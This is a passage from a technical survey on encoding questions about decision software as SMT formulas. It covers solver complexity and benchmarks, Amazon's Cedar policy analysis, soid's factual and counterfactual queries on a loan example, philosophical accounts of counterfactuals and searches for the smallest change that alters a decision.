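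### Why decidable does not mean fast

With widths fixed at 32 or 64 bits, satisfiability in QF_FPBV is NP-complete. One can check a proposed assignment quickly by doing the arithmetic, and the theory includes plain true/false formulas, for which the problem is already NP-complete. *Complexity of Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics* (Kovásznai, Fröhlich and Biere, 2016) shows that if the formula can specify any width, satisfiability for quantifier-free bit-vectors is NEXPTIME-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions may take exponential time to check. The problem is harder because a formula can declare a million-bit variable in a few characters, while the circuit for it needs a million columns. Decision programs use standard widths, so their formulas fall in the NP-complete case.

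Some very short formulas are hard to solve. For example, solving p × q = N ∧ p > 1 ∧ q > 1, with bit-vectors wide enough to hold the product, means factoring N, and no published method for ordinary computers does this quickly when N is large. A decision program is unlikely to factor numbers, but it may well multiply two unknown inputs, which produces the same kind of circuit.

Competition results give a better idea of typical cases. SMT-COMP (2025), the annual contest for SMT solvers, tested solvers on 527 formulas that combine bit-vectors and floats, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per formula. Bitwuzla and cvc5 solved all of them, and Bitwuzla averaged about one second per formula. Z3-Owl, a solver derived from Z3, solved 510, and the base version entered alongside it solved 501. Within 24 seconds, Bitwuzla solved 523 formulas, but the base version solved only 404. Since soid uses Z3, a different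 solver might well answer some of its queries faster.

Floats on their own were harder, at least on the contest's selection of formulas. SMT-COMP (2025) reports that Bitwuzla solved 255 of 275 and ran out of time on the other 20. Adding arrays caused few failures, and Bitwuzla solved 624 of the 627 formulas in SMT-COMP's *QF_ABVFP (Single Query Track)* (2025). In the division for floating-point theories with quantifiers, SMT-COMP's *FPArith (Single Query Track)* (2025), it left 98 of 1,849 unsolved. These sets contain different problems, so the failure rates reflect who contributed the formulas as much as the theories.

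No single solver is best on every formula. SMT-LIB, the library that supplies the contest's problems, includes a formula generated by KLEE that contains 300 floating-point subtractions. In 2021, Bitwuzla solved it in 14 seconds and Z3 in 126. COLIBRI, which works largely by narrowing the range of values each variable can take, took 2.5 seconds, though an earlier version had run for 600 seconds in 2017 without an answer. An investigator whose query times out should try another solver before concluding that solvers can't answer the question.

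More hardware also helps, but less than one might hope. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) reports that the best sequential solver in the 2026 SAT contest solved 276 problems, with up to 5,000 seconds for each. KIT's own parallel solver, Mallob, solved 301 on 800 processor cores, with up to 200 seconds for each. Mallob produced answers much sooner, but it had 32 times as much total computing time available and solved only 25 more problems.

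### Choosing a theory

Bit-vectors and floats are the natural choice for questions about what the code did. Other theories can take less computation to solve or can express things that fixed-width numbers cannot. All the entries below are for formulas without quantifiers.

| Theory | What it can express | Decidable? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear real arithmetic | Sums, constant multiples and comparisons of real numbers | Yes | Low; polynomial time for a plain list of constraints |
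| Linear integer arithmetic | The same for whole numbers | Yes | NP-complete even for a plain list |
| Non-linear real arithmetic | Products of real variables | Yes | Doubly exponential at worst for the standard method |
| Non-linear integer arithmetic | Products of whole-number variables | No | The solver may never answer |
| Bit-vectors | Machine integers, with wraparound | Yes | Grows with width; multiplication and division are worst |
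| Floating-point numbers | Rounding, infinities and NaN | Yes | Large circuits for every operation |
| Arrays | Reads and writes at unknown positions | Yes, if the theories of positions and entries are | Grows with the number of reads and writes |
| Strings | Joining, lengths and pattern matching | Depends on the operations allowed | Hard to predict |

Replacing machine numbers with ideal ones can lead the solver to prove something false or to return an input that the program cannot receive. In the 16-bit loan example, the solver rules out an approval that the program would in fact give. A solver for real arithmetic can also return an input of exactly 1/3, which no binary floating-point variable can hold. The second error is easier to catch, since running the program on the nearest value will often expose it. Learned models make the choice between machine and ideal numbers harder, and neural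 networks have their own specialised solvers.

Lists of unknown length fit none of these theories well, because they are usually defined recursively and solvers are poor at the induction that recursion requires. *DueList* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2026) illustrates the problem with a family benefits program that gives a parent 0, 1 or 2 points for each child, depending on the custody arrangement, and adds them up. Suppose we ask whether a parent with at least one child can score more than 2. The DueList tool, which runs on top of an ordinary SMT solver, first replaces the list with its length and lets the score be any number. The solver returns a length of 1 and a score of 10. DueList then tries a list with exactly one child, for which the highest score is 2, so it excludes that length and starts again. The next attempt uses two children and succeeds.

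Like DPLL(T), DueList finds candidate solutions using a crude version of the problem, then uses a more exact version to accept them or rule them out. If the crude version is unsatisfiable, so is the original, because any solution to the original would also satisfy the crude version. On 752 test problems, DueList beat existing solvers on the vast majority of those they could already handle and solved others they could not.

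### Cedar, a language designed for the solver

Another option is to restrict the programming language so that difficult formulas never arise. Amazon Web Services did this with Cedar, its open-source language for access control. A Cedar policy permits or forbids requests by a user to perform an action on a resource. The system allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. Policies can refer to stored data, such as who owns a document or which team someone belongs to.

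*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy language whose designers left out general loops, side effects and division. A policy can search only by testing membership of sets and groups. It can add and subtract integers, but can multiply them only by constants. The loan program could still be written in Cedar, since it only doubles the debt, subtracts and compares. So could a rule that debt may not exceed 40% of income, written as 5 × debt ≤ 2 × income. Cedar could not express a rule that multiplies a variable interest rate by a variable balance.

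Cedar's integers have 64 bits, and an overflow causes an error instead of wrapping round. Cedar ignores any policy that produces an error when it makes a decision (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024, *How We Built Cedar*). This is safe for the loan program, because if a very large debt caused an overflow, no policy would permit the loan and Cedar would refuse it by default. An overflow in a "forbid" policy is less safe, because it would remove the prohibition. The translation to SMT represents every result as either a value or an error, so a query covers these cases too.

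Cedar's *symbolic compiler* translates a policy into a formula one expression at a time. It joins the two sides of each conditional with ite, so it doesn't have to handle each path separately. The hard part is encoding group membership. Consider a policy that applies only if team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. Real Cedar data cannot contain such a circle, so the policy never applies. Unless the formula rules out circles, the solver would find data containing one and report a false alarm. Cutler and colleagues add a rule that no team contains itself, directly or indirectly, but state it only for the teams and other objects that the policy's own expressions can refer to, here A and B. Stating it for all teams would require a quantifier, which would make the encoding undecidable. Any one policy refers to finitely many objects, so the formula needs no quantifiers.

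#### Finding a request on which two policies differ

One example is an application for to-do lists. In the original policies, a "permit" policy lets any user create a list and view the lists they own, and a separate "forbid" policy stops interns from creating lists. Someone then simplifies the policies by moving the exception for interns into the "permit" policy. To check the change, the compiler produces one formula for "the old policies allow this request" and another for "the new policies allow it", and the solver looks for a request that makes exactly one of them true. For viewing one's own lists, the old formula is true for everyone and the new one is true for everyone except interns, so the solver returns a request by an intern to view their own lists. The edit accidentally removed that right, and limiting the exception to creating lists restores it. If the formula stating that the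 two results differ had been unsatisfiable, the old and new policies would have agreed on every possible request.

The solver's raw answer can't be used directly as an example, because it assigns groups to every user who could exist, not just those in the request, and may contain circular memberships among users and teams that the policies never mention. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) presents a procedure that keeps the solver's answer for everything the policies refer to, removes all group memberships from everything else, and writes out the result as a finite set of data. Someone can then run the policies on that data and see the two decisions differ.

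#### What Amazon proved

Torlak proves that analyses built in this way are *sound* and *complete*. If a sound analysis reports that a property holds, the property holds for every well-formed request and set of data. If a complete analysis returns a counterexample, the counterexample is well-formed and violates the property. Zelkova, Amazon's older tool for analyzing its cloud access rules, runs about a billion times a day and uses an encoding that is sound but not complete.

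Torlak's proof, unlike the 2024 proof, which was on paper, is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. An earlier attempt in another proof language, Dafny, had grown to about 8,000 lines for only part of Cedar and was hard to maintain. The Lean version divides the main theorem in two. The first half shows that the compiler's output matches Cedar's ordinary decision for policies with no symbols left in them. The second half shows that compiling a policy and then filling in values gives the same result as filling in the values and then compiling. Together they imply that the compiled formula agrees with the policy on every input, and the step that combines them takes four lines. The supporting proofs took 505 hours of work and about 21,700 lines, and they exposed subtle bugs in how the compiler simplified formulas and handled errors.

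The proof does not cover everything that runs. In *Lean*, De Moura lists the solver and the code that writes formulas in its input format as parts that users have to trust. The proof also leaves out the production service, a separate program written in Rust, which Amazon tests against the Lean version every day on random inputs. Disselkoen and colleagues report that random testing of this and similar kinds found 21 bugs in other parts of Cedar.

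The queries are fast. Cutler and colleagues checked whether rewritten policies for three applications were equivalent to the originals. Each check took 75.1 milliseconds on average, including the translation. Torlak ran all eight published example applications through a demonstration tool, which found possible mistakes in three of them. The median query in each application took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. But the largest of these examples had only 15 policies, so these times are weak evidence of how fast the queries would be for an organisation with thousands.

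## How questions about actual and hypothetical behaviour are encoded

Π describes what a program does with every input it covers. To ask a question about the program, an investigator has to specify which inputs and which behaviour the question concerns. In soid, both specifications are short formulas. The investigator can combine them with Π in three ways, to ask what the program did, what it might have done or what it would have done.

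### The parts of a query

A program's inputs are its environment and state variables. Judson and colleagues also define *decision variables*, which hold what the program computes from those inputs, including intermediate results. In the loan program, the income x, the debt y and the number of late payments n are environment variables, and the score and the final decision a are decision variables.

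A query uses up to three formulas:

- the *scenario* φ, which fixes or limits the inputs;
- the *behaviour* β, a condition on the decision variables, such as a = 1 or "the score is at least 45";
- F, which describes the actual situation by setting every input to its logged value, so that exactly one combination of inputs satisfies it.

For a hypothetical question, the investigator also chooses between "might" and "would". The investigator can write these questions without reading the code, but needs to know what the inputs and outputs mean.

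For example, an applicant might have an income of 80, a debt of 10 and three late payments. The score is 80 − 20 − 20 = 40, so the program refuses the loan. F is the formula x = 80 ∧ y = 10 ∧ n = 3.

### From one situation to a family

When the question is about what actually happened, φ is simply F. For a hypothetical question, the investigator loosens φ by replacing one or more of its equations with something weaker. Replacing n = 3 with 0 ≤ n ≤ 3, for instance, gives

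φ = (x = 80 ∧ y = 10 ∧ 0 ≤ n ≤ 3).

The actual situation still satisfies φ, so soid excludes it by adding ¬F. The inputs that satisfy φ ∧ ¬F are the family of counterfactuals, in this case the same applicant with zero, one or two late payments.

Leaving F in would distort the answers. Suppose we ask whether the program would have approved this applicant with any other number of late payments up to three. The correct answer is yes, because the score is 60 in all three cases. But if the actual situation were still in the family, the solver could return n = 3 as a counterexample, which only repeats that the program refused the loan. Similarly, the answer to "might the program have refused?" would always be yes, because it did refuse.

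Judson and colleagues call a formula a *relaxation* if each of its parts restricts a single input, and they limit soid's scenarios to relaxations with the actual situation removed. This rules out a scenario like "the income and the debt are both lower by the same amount", which links two inputs. They chose this limit to keep queries simple, and their proofs do not depend on it.

### The three encodings

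The encodings are:

- factual: (φ ∧ Π) → β is valid;
- would: (φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π) → β is valid;
- might: φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π ∧ β is satisfiable.

Theorems 5.5 and 5.6 in the 2023 technical report show that these formulas give the right answers, provided that Π exactly represents what the program does up to the step limit. (The version that Judson and colleagues published in 2024 numbers them 5.4 and 5.5.)

The argument for the factual encoding is by cases on the values assigned to the variables. If the inputs differ from the logged ones, φ is false, so the implication is true whatever β is. If the inputs match but the output is not what the program computes from them, Π is false and the implication is again true. The only remaining assignment pairs the logged inputs with the program's actual output, so the implication is valid exactly when that output satisfies β.

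The "would" encoding works the same way, except that one assignment is left for each member of the family. The implication is valid exactly when the program's output satisfies β for every member. In the "might" encoding, a satisfying assignment consists of inputs from the family and the output the program computes from them, and that output must satisfy β. Such an assignment exists exactly when at least one member of the family shows the behaviour.

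A "would" statement about β is therefore false exactly when the program might have done ¬β, so the solver tests the statement by searching for such a counterexample.

The might formula in Theorem 5.6 looks longer than the one above. Writing X for φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π, it is X ∧ (X → β). Since X → β means the same as ¬X ∨ β, we can rewrite it as

X ∧ (¬X ∨ β) = (X ∧ ¬X) ∨ (X ∧ β) = X ∧ β,

which is the short version. The extra X at the front is essential. The implication X → β alone is satisfiable for almost any question, because an applicant with an income of 81 makes X false and so makes the implication true.

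Algorithm 2, the pseudocode for soid, contains a negation that is absent from the theorems. For factual and would queries, it sets the formula to ¬(X → β), omitting the ¬F part of X in the factual case, and then checks whether that formula is valid. Implemented literally, this check would always answer no, whatever the program did, because the formula is equivalent to X ∧ ¬β, which is false for every applicant outside the scenario. The pseudocode agrees with the theorems if it is read to mean that soid passes the negated formula to Z3 and reports the original as valid if Z3 finds the negated one unsatisfiable.

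### Four questions about a refused loan

With F as above, four questions about the applicant look like this:

| Question | Scenario φ | Formula the solver tries to satisfy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the program refuse? | F | φ ∧ Π ∧ ¬(a = 0) | Unsatisfiable, so yes |
| Would it have approved with 0 to 2 late payments? | x = 80 ∧ y = 10 ∧ 0 ≤ n ≤ 2 | φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π ∧ ¬(a = 1) | Unsatisfiable, so yes |
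| Might it have approved with a debt of 0 to 9? | x = 80 ∧ 0 ≤ y ≤ 9 ∧ n = 3 | φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π ∧ a = 1 | Satisfiable, for example by y = 5 and a = 1, so yes |
| Would it have approved with a debt of 0 to 9? | x = 80 ∧ 0 ≤ y ≤ 9 ∧ n = 3 | φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π ∧ ¬(a = 1) | Satisfiable, for example by y = 9 and a = 0, so no |

The factual query gives no more information than an ordinary run of the program would. Judson and colleagues include it partly for completeness, but it can also test conditions on internal values, such as whether the score was within 10 points of the cut-off. In the crash, it would confirm that the vehicle moved because the software decided to move, and not because, say, the brakes failed. The same formulas can also be the basis for zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a company prove that its program complied with a rule without revealing the program.

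In the second question, ¬F has no effect, because the scenario already rules out three late payments. The score is 60 throughout the family. A further *would* query shows that the program would also have refused with 4 to 12 late payments, since the score stays at 40. So with this income and debt, having more than two late payments was necessary and sufficient for refusal. Judson and colleagues call this the simplest possible notion of a cause.

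The last two questions share a family but have different answers. With three late payments the score is 60 − 2y, so the program approves debts up to 5 and refuses larger ones. A debt of 5 gives exactly 50, and a debt of 9 gives 42. For the might query, the solver could just as well have returned a debt of 0. An answer of 5 is much more useful to an applicant who wants to know how much debt to pay off, but getting it reliably requires searching for the smallest change. The answers don't show how common each outcome is. The program approves six of the ten whole-number debts, but the would query would also have failed if the program had approved nine or none.

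A "yes" to a would query or a "no" to a might query proves something about the whole family. The other two answers each come with a single example, which anyone can check by running the program on it. *The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) gives language models a similar pair of tasks, in which they must predict which lines of a program will run on a given input, then change the input so that the program reaches a branch it had missed. Across 445 pairs and 13 models, doing well on one task did not translate into success on both together. As with Gordian, a model's suggestion could support a might statement once running the program confirms it, but could not prove a would statement about a large family.

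### When a yes means nothing

If the investigator copies F into the scenario and forgets to loosen it, no input satisfies F ∧ ¬F, so the family is empty. The would formula is then valid, so the answer is yes both when the investigator asks whether the program would have approved and when they ask whether it would have refused. A mistaken range such as 2 ≤ n ≤ 0 has the same effect. The encoding is still correct, because any statement about every member of an empty family is true, which is called *vacuous truth*.

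Philosophers have the same problem with ordinary language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), all the standard analyses make any conditional with an impossible "if" part trivially true. One of its examples is "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have eliminated world hunger." Some philosophers accept that this sentence is true and explain why it sounds false, while others revise the analysis by adding impossible worlds. An investigator can avoid the dispute by first using the solver to check whether φ ∧ ¬F is satisfiable, although Algorithm 2 does not include this check.

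The check catches only scenarios that contradict themselves. A scenario with −7 late payments, or with another car in the middle of a building, still passes. The solver may then use such a scenario to refute a "would" statement that holds in every realistic one, so φ has to include sensible limits on each input.

The encoding of the program can also leave out inputs. Suppose the lender's code runs an extra check on debts from 6 to 9, and the check exceeds the step limit. By definition Π includes unfinished runs, but if the symbolic execution engine discards them, no entry covers these debts. The solver then finds no debt from 0 to 9 that leads to anything other than approval, so it answers yes to the would query in the last row of the table, even though an applicant with a debt of 7 would have received no decision. If the missing run is the actual one, even the factual query gives contradictory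 answers, because "the program refused" and "the program approved" both come out true.

This matters all the more because failing to decide in time counts against the program, and those are exactly the runs that would disappear. Only the answers that depend on finding nothing are at risk. If the solver does return an example, the example came from a run that finished, so it stands. A separate query can also reveal the gap. Writing π₁ to πₖ for the path constraints in Π, the investigator can ask the solver to satisfy

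φ ∧ ¬F ∧ ¬(π₁ ∨ … ∨ πₖ).

Any satisfying assignment is a member of the family that Π doesn't cover. Keeping the unfinished runs creates a smaller problem. If the variable for moving the car starts at 0, a car that has decided to wait looks the same as one that hasn't decided yet. A second variable that the program sets to 1 when it finishes would distinguish them.

### One decision at a time

These formulas rely on a definition of a hypothetical situation, which Judson and colleagues call a counterfactual. It consists of a logged sequence of program states, an alternative sequence, and a moment called the *keyframe*. The two sequences must agree up to the keyframe. After it, the environment variables in the alternative sequence must not change.

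The rule about the time before the keyframe is called *non-backtracking*. Lewis (1979), whose work on counterfactuals Judson and colleagues draw on, argues that people ordinarily reason this way, treating the past as fixed when they imagine a different present. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a friend sitting on the edge of a roof. If we hold the past fixed, we say "If your friend were to jump, they would fall to their death." If we instead reason backwards to what must have led to the jump, we say "If your friend had jumped, they would have put up a net first."

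Judson and colleagues do not require the altered present to be reachable from the logged past. The investigator can "wave a magic wand" and move the other car half a metre to the left without explaining how it got there. This saves a lot of modelling, but it can produce inputs that are inconsistent with each other. In the log, the other car is at 1.376. Suppose the software had also stored the car's position a tenth of a second earlier, 1.370, and uses the difference to estimate its speed as 0.06 units per second. If the investigator moves the car to 1.0 but leaves the stored value alone, the estimate becomes −3.7. The software might then stop because the car appears to be reversing fast, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that it stopped because of the car's position.

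*Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) describes the same difficulty in data recorded over time. Changing each time step independently leads to incoherent sequences, so the paper's method makes its changes in a learned representation that captures how the steps depend on one another. In soid, the investigator would have to add a condition that ties the stored position to the new one. A relaxation cannot express a condition that involves two inputs, so the limit on scenarios is a drawback here.

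Judson and colleagues freeze the environment after the keyframe because they want to judge an agent's purpose. They argue that what the agent would have decided to try matters more for this than what it would have achieved, because outcomes also depend on other agents and on chance. But freezing the environment also limits each answer to a single decision. If soid proves that the car would have waited if the other car had signalled left, that does not prove the crash would have been avoided. The car might have waited, taken a new sensor reading a moment later and driven into the same collision.

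### Similar situations and chosen families

Judson and colleagues take their notation for counterfactuals, and the distinction between would and might, from David Lewis, but their would-conditionals work differently from his. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis holds that "if A had been true, C would have been true" is true, roughly, when C is true in the situations most similar to the actual one among those where A is true. In soid, C has to be true in every situation in the family, however different from the actual one.

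For the refused applicant, Lewis's account and soid can differ on the statement "if the debt had been different, the program would still have refused". If debts are counted in whole thousands, the most similar ones are 9 and 11, which give scores of 42 and 38. The program refuses both, so the statement is true on Lewis's account. In soid, with a family of all other debts from 0 to 40, the statement is false because the program would not refuse the applicant at a debt of 5.

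The statement "if the debt had been different and no more than 5, the program would still have refused" adds a condition, and it is false on both accounts. For Lewis, the added condition turned a true statement into a false one, and he thought that ordinary conditionals behave like this. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" can be true even though "if I had struck this match in a room without oxygen, it would have lit" is false. In soid, adding a condition can't make a true would statement false, because every member of the smaller family was already in the larger one. Its would statements are closer to what philosophers call *strict conditionals*, which require C to hold in all the relevant situations where A does. Strict conditionals are less popular than Lewis's approach but have recently made a comeback. They suit investigators because a proof that covers debts from 0 to 5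 also covers a debt of 3, with no further query.

Excluding the actual situation also departs from Lewis's account. Lewis holds that nothing is more similar to the actual situation than itself, so if A is already true, whether the conditional is true depends only on what actually happened. On his account, "If the debt had been at most 10, the program would have approved" is false because the debt was 10 and the program refused.

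Judson and colleagues considered adding a similarity measure, which would require the distance between the actual and the hypothetical state to stay below some constant. They left it out because a measure that is adequate for large programs and for complex social and physical systems may be extremely difficult to define. Instead, they trust the investigator to choose the right scenarios.

The philosophical debate supports their caution. Kit Fine objected to Lewis's original proposal with the sentence "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war", where the button launches missiles at Russia. The sentence seems true, but a world in which the button short-circuits and nothing happens looks far more like ours than one that has had a nuclear war. Lewis replied with a ranked list of criteria for similarity, the first of which was to avoid large violations of natural law,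 and other philosophers then found counterexamples. If experts can't agree on a measure for such short sentences, a court is unlikely to agree on one for driving software.

Lewis thought that counterfactuals are vague and that context settles what they mean. He argued that if Caesar had been in command in Korea, we could correctly say in one context that he would have used the atom bomb, and in another that he would have used catapults. In soid, the written scenario provides the context, so two sides in a dispute can both have proofs. The applicant can prove that the program would have approved any debt from 0 to 5, and the lender can prove that it would have refused any debt from 6 to 9. They may still disagree about which family of scenarios matters, and no solver can decide that. But each side has to write its family down, so a judge can see exactly what the proof covers.

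### When changing one input would change another

Most of the scenarios so far change one input and leave the rest alone, but in reality a smaller debt might also have meant fewer late payments. *Causal models* account for this with equations that define how each variable depends on others. To evaluate "if the debt had been 7", one replaces the equation that determines the debt with the value 7 and recalculates everything that depends on it. This is called an *intervention*. Judson and colleagues describe Halpern and Pearl's work, which takes this approach, as the canonical logical and computational treatment of counterfactuals.

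Suppose that people with debts of 8 or more make three late payments and everyone else makes one. If we intervene in the causal model to set the applicant's debt to 7, the number of late payments falls to one, the score is 80 − 14 = 66, and the program approves the loan. If we change only the debt in soid, the late payments stay at three, the score is 80 − 14 − 20 = 46, and the program refuses. The causal model describes what would have happened to this person, while the soid query shows how the program responds to debt alone, which is what matters if someone suspects that the code gives debt the wrong weight.

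The investigator can bring the two closer by adding the causal assumption to the scenario:

(y ≥ 8 → n = 3) ∧ (y < 8 → n = 1).

This links two inputs, so it isn't a relaxation, but the theorems still apply. With an income of 80, the "would" query then proves that the program approves every debt from 0 to 7. If debts up to 9 are allowed, the query fails only at 8 and 9.

The investigator has to remove the added assumption when the question is about late payments. An intervention that sets late payments to one would remove the equation for them and leave the debt at 10, giving a score of 60 and an approval. If the investigator keeps the assumption and also fixes the debt at 10, then n = 1 contradicts the scenario, so the family is empty and every "would" statement about it is true. If the debt is left open, the solver has to lower it to below 8 to account for the single late payment, which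 is a form of backtracking. A causal model removes the equation by rule, but in soid removing the assumption is up to the investigator.

Soid handles complicated conditions better than accounts based on interventions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most of these accounts can handle only very simple "if" parts, such as a combination of definite facts, and extending them is an open research problem. The condition "if the debt had been below 6 or the income above 90" does not specify which values an intervention should set. Soid encodes it as a formula, and the would query covers every case that satisfies it.

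### Systems that act over time

To find out whether the crash itself would have happened, one has to follow a sequence of decisions. The encoding could in principle be extended by using one copy of Π per decision and connecting them with a formula T that describes how the road changes in between:

Π(I₁, D₁) ∧ T(I₁, D₁, I₂) ∧ Π(I₂, D₂) ∧ …

Here I₁ and D₁ are the inputs and decisions at the first moment, I₂ and D₂ those at the second, and so on. The formula would grow quickly. If each decision has 19 paths, as in the most complex crash queries, two decisions have up to 361 combinations of paths and ten have about six trillion. T is probably the harder problem, because it would have to specify how the other driver would have reacted, and the two sides in a court case might never agree on that.

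Research on explaining reinforcement-learned agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, usually considers one alternative sequence at a time rather than a whole family. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six works that compare what an agent did with a sequence in which one or more actions differ. In one version, the user proposes an action and the agent's normal policy then takes over. The explanation compares the two sequences, for example by the rewards they earn or the actions they contain. With soid, the user instead changes the situation and asks about the action. The comparisons can show what a different action would have led to, which soid cannot, but they require a way to predict how the environment would respond.

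In *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026) obtain proofs about sequences that never end. Their systems receive inputs and produce outputs at every time step, and have finitely many internal states. One example is a program that grants two users access to a shared resource, but never grants user 2 access again once user 1 has made a request. Suppose both users make a request at every step, and the program only ever grants access to user 1. A *sufficient reason* for an outcome is a set of events in the sequence that guarantees it however everything else changes. The smallest sufficient reason why user 2 never gets access is a single event, user 1's request at the first step.

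A *contrastive explanation* is a similar sequence with a different outcome. If the question is why user 1 ever gets access, the closest contrasting sequence is one in which user 1 never makes a request. Removing only some of user 1's requests would not change the outcome, because the program grants every one that remains.

In soid, one can test whether a set of inputs is a sufficient reason for a decision by fixing those inputs, leaving the others open and asking whether the program would always have made the same decision. For the refused applicant, no two inputs are sufficient, because a high enough income, a low enough debt or a clean payment record would each have led to approval with the other two inputs unchanged. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe show that checking reasons and explanations over infinite sequences is PSPACE-complete, which researchers generally believe makes it harder than the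 NP-complete problems that arise from a single decision in QF_FPBV. Their method also starts from a finite-state description of the system, which someone would have to produce before applying the method to driving code.

*Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) also uses Lewis's idea of similarity. It adds his counterfactuals to a logic about what several agents know as time passes, with whole executions in place of possible worlds. It allows ties between equally close executions, like the debts of 9 and 11 above. A designer can use the logic to state a requirement in advance, for example that whenever an agent does not receive an offer, it knows of some counterfactual explanation for getting one. If the lender's system met such a requirement, every refused applicant would know of some change that would have led to an offer, and nobody would have to investigate afterwards.

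## Finding the smallest change that alters a decision

When a might query succeeds, the solver returns whichever example it finds first. The refused applicant from the previous section, with an income of 80, a debt of 10 and three late payments, could learn that the program would have approved them with an income of 5,000. That is true but doesn't help them decide what to do next. To find the smallest change that works, one adds a limit on the example's distance from the applicant's actual values and lowers it until no example remains.

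### The search loop

A simple distance multiplies the change in each input by a weight and adds up the results:

dist = w₁·|x − 80| + w₂·|y − 10| + w₃·|n − 3|.

Absolute values cause no difficulty, because |x − 80| is just ite(x ≥ 80, x − 80, 80 − x). The query for an approval within distance δ is

φ ∧ Π ∧ a = 1 ∧ dist ≤ δ,

where φ keeps the inputs within sensible ranges. The query doesn't need ¬F, because the program refused the actual applicant and a = 1 already rules that case out. The search goes as follows.

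1. Solve the query with no limit on the distance. If it is unsatisfiable, no change within φ leads to approval.
2. Work out the distance D of the example that the solver returns.
3. Add dist < D and solve again. If there is a new example, go back to step 2. If there is none, the last example is a nearest one.

With every weight set to 1, the solver might first return an income of 120 (distance 40), then a debt of 5 (distance 5), then two late payments (distance 1). No whole-number change is smaller than 1, so the next call is unsatisfiable, which proves that no closer change exists.

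If the inputs can be fractions, each answer might improve on the last by only a tiny amount, and the loop might never end. Binary search avoids this by halving the range of possible distances with each call. After scaling the distance to run from 0 to 1, one asks the solver for an example within 0.5. If there is one, the next limit is 0.25, and if not, it is 0.75. Ten calls locate the smallest distance to within 0.001, and 17 locate it to within 0.00001. The search ends with an example and a smaller distance within which the solver has proved that no example exists.

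Some solvers optimise directly, which is called *optimization modulo theories*. *Exploiting Partial Assignments in Optimization Modulo Theories* (Masina and Sebastiani, 2025) describes the usual method. Whenever the solver finds a workable combination of basic statements, a separate procedure finds the best values for that combination, and the solver then searches for a better solution. On the loan program, the first combination might include n > 2, where the best change is to reduce debt by 5. The next might include n ≤ 2, where the best change is one fewer late payment, and a third call finds nothing closer. Such solvers exist for bit-vectors and floating-point numbers as well as ordinary arithmetic. A user can stop them early and take the best example so far, but without a proof that it is the nearest.

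### What counts as small

One fewer late payment, 5 less debt or 10 more income would each have been just enough to change the decision. Which change is smallest depends on how we measure them. Suppose incomes range from 0 to 200, debts from 0 to 50 and late payments from 0 to 12.

| Measure | One late payment fewer | 5 less debt | 10 more income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money in thousands | 1 | 5 | 10 |
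| Money in millions | 1 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Each change divided by the input's range | 0.083 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

A different change is smallest in each row, although the program and the applicant are the same. If we instead count how many inputs change, all three changes tie.

Fixing an input also changes the answer. The applicant can't undo a late payment, so it makes sense to add n = 3 to φ. With money in thousands and equal weights, the nearest change is then to reduce debt by 5. If we instead measure by the largest change to any one input, the nearest change involves both income and debt, such as raising income by 2 and reducing debt by 4. With debt fixed too, the applicant has to raise income by 10, and there is no answer if all three inputs are fixed.

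Asking for every change that no other change beats on all counts avoids the need to choose weights. If income and debt change in whole thousands, this applicant has seven such changes: one fewer late payment, and six combinations of income and debt, ranging from 10 thousand more income to 5 thousand less debt. The applicant can then choose among them, which seems better than having a lender's engineer decide how much debt is equivalent to one late payment. *Generalized Optimization Modulo Theories* (Tsiskaridze, Barrett and Tinelli, 2024) gives a framework that covers problems with several objectives like this one.

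### Gradient search and solver search

Most work on nearest changes concerns learned models and doesn't use solvers. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed finding a new input x′ that makes

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

as small as possible, where x is the actual input, f(x′) is the model's output, y′ is the desired output and d is a distance. The number λ sets how much it matters to hit the target, and they raise it until the output is close enough. To minimise the expression they use ADAM, a standard method for training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts x′ in the direction that reduces it fastest.

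This is practical on very large networks, but the search can stop at a point that is better than those nearby and worse than one further away. Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random points and keep the best result, though every run could still miss a closer change. In the loan program, for example, the score jumps by 20 between three and two late payments but doesn't otherwise vary with their number. A search that starts from the actual applicant and follows slopes would adjust only income and debt, so it would not find that one fewer late payment is enough.

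Their own experiment also shows how much the choice of distance measure affects the answer. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then looked for the smallest change that would have given each student an average prediction. For one student with a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, using plain squared distance gave a grade-point average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. When they adjusted the distance for how widely each input varies, the result was 2.9 and 34.1.

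Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, replaced the gradient search with an SMT solver. Their method, MACE, encodes the model and the distance as formulas and runs the halving search with Z3. They applied it to decision trees, random forests (groups of trees that vote), logistic regression and neural networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons. They used the Adult and Credit datasets as examples of loan approval, and COMPAS, which concerns pretrial bail. For each model and dataset, they took 500 people who had received the unfavourable prediction.

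MACE found an answer for everyone. On average, its changes were 70.2% smaller than those of competing methods on Adult, 75.4% smaller on Credit and 21.1% smaller on COMPAS. These averages somewhat overstate its advantage, because one competing method only looked for the most similar real person in the dataset with the other outcome, and a real person is rarely right at the decision boundary. Actionable Recourse is a fairer comparison, since it uses exact optimisation, though only for linear models. On Adult, when both methods minimised the sum of the changes, MACE's changes were only 3% to 5% smaller. But Actionable Recourse produced a usable answer for just 18% of people in that dataset.

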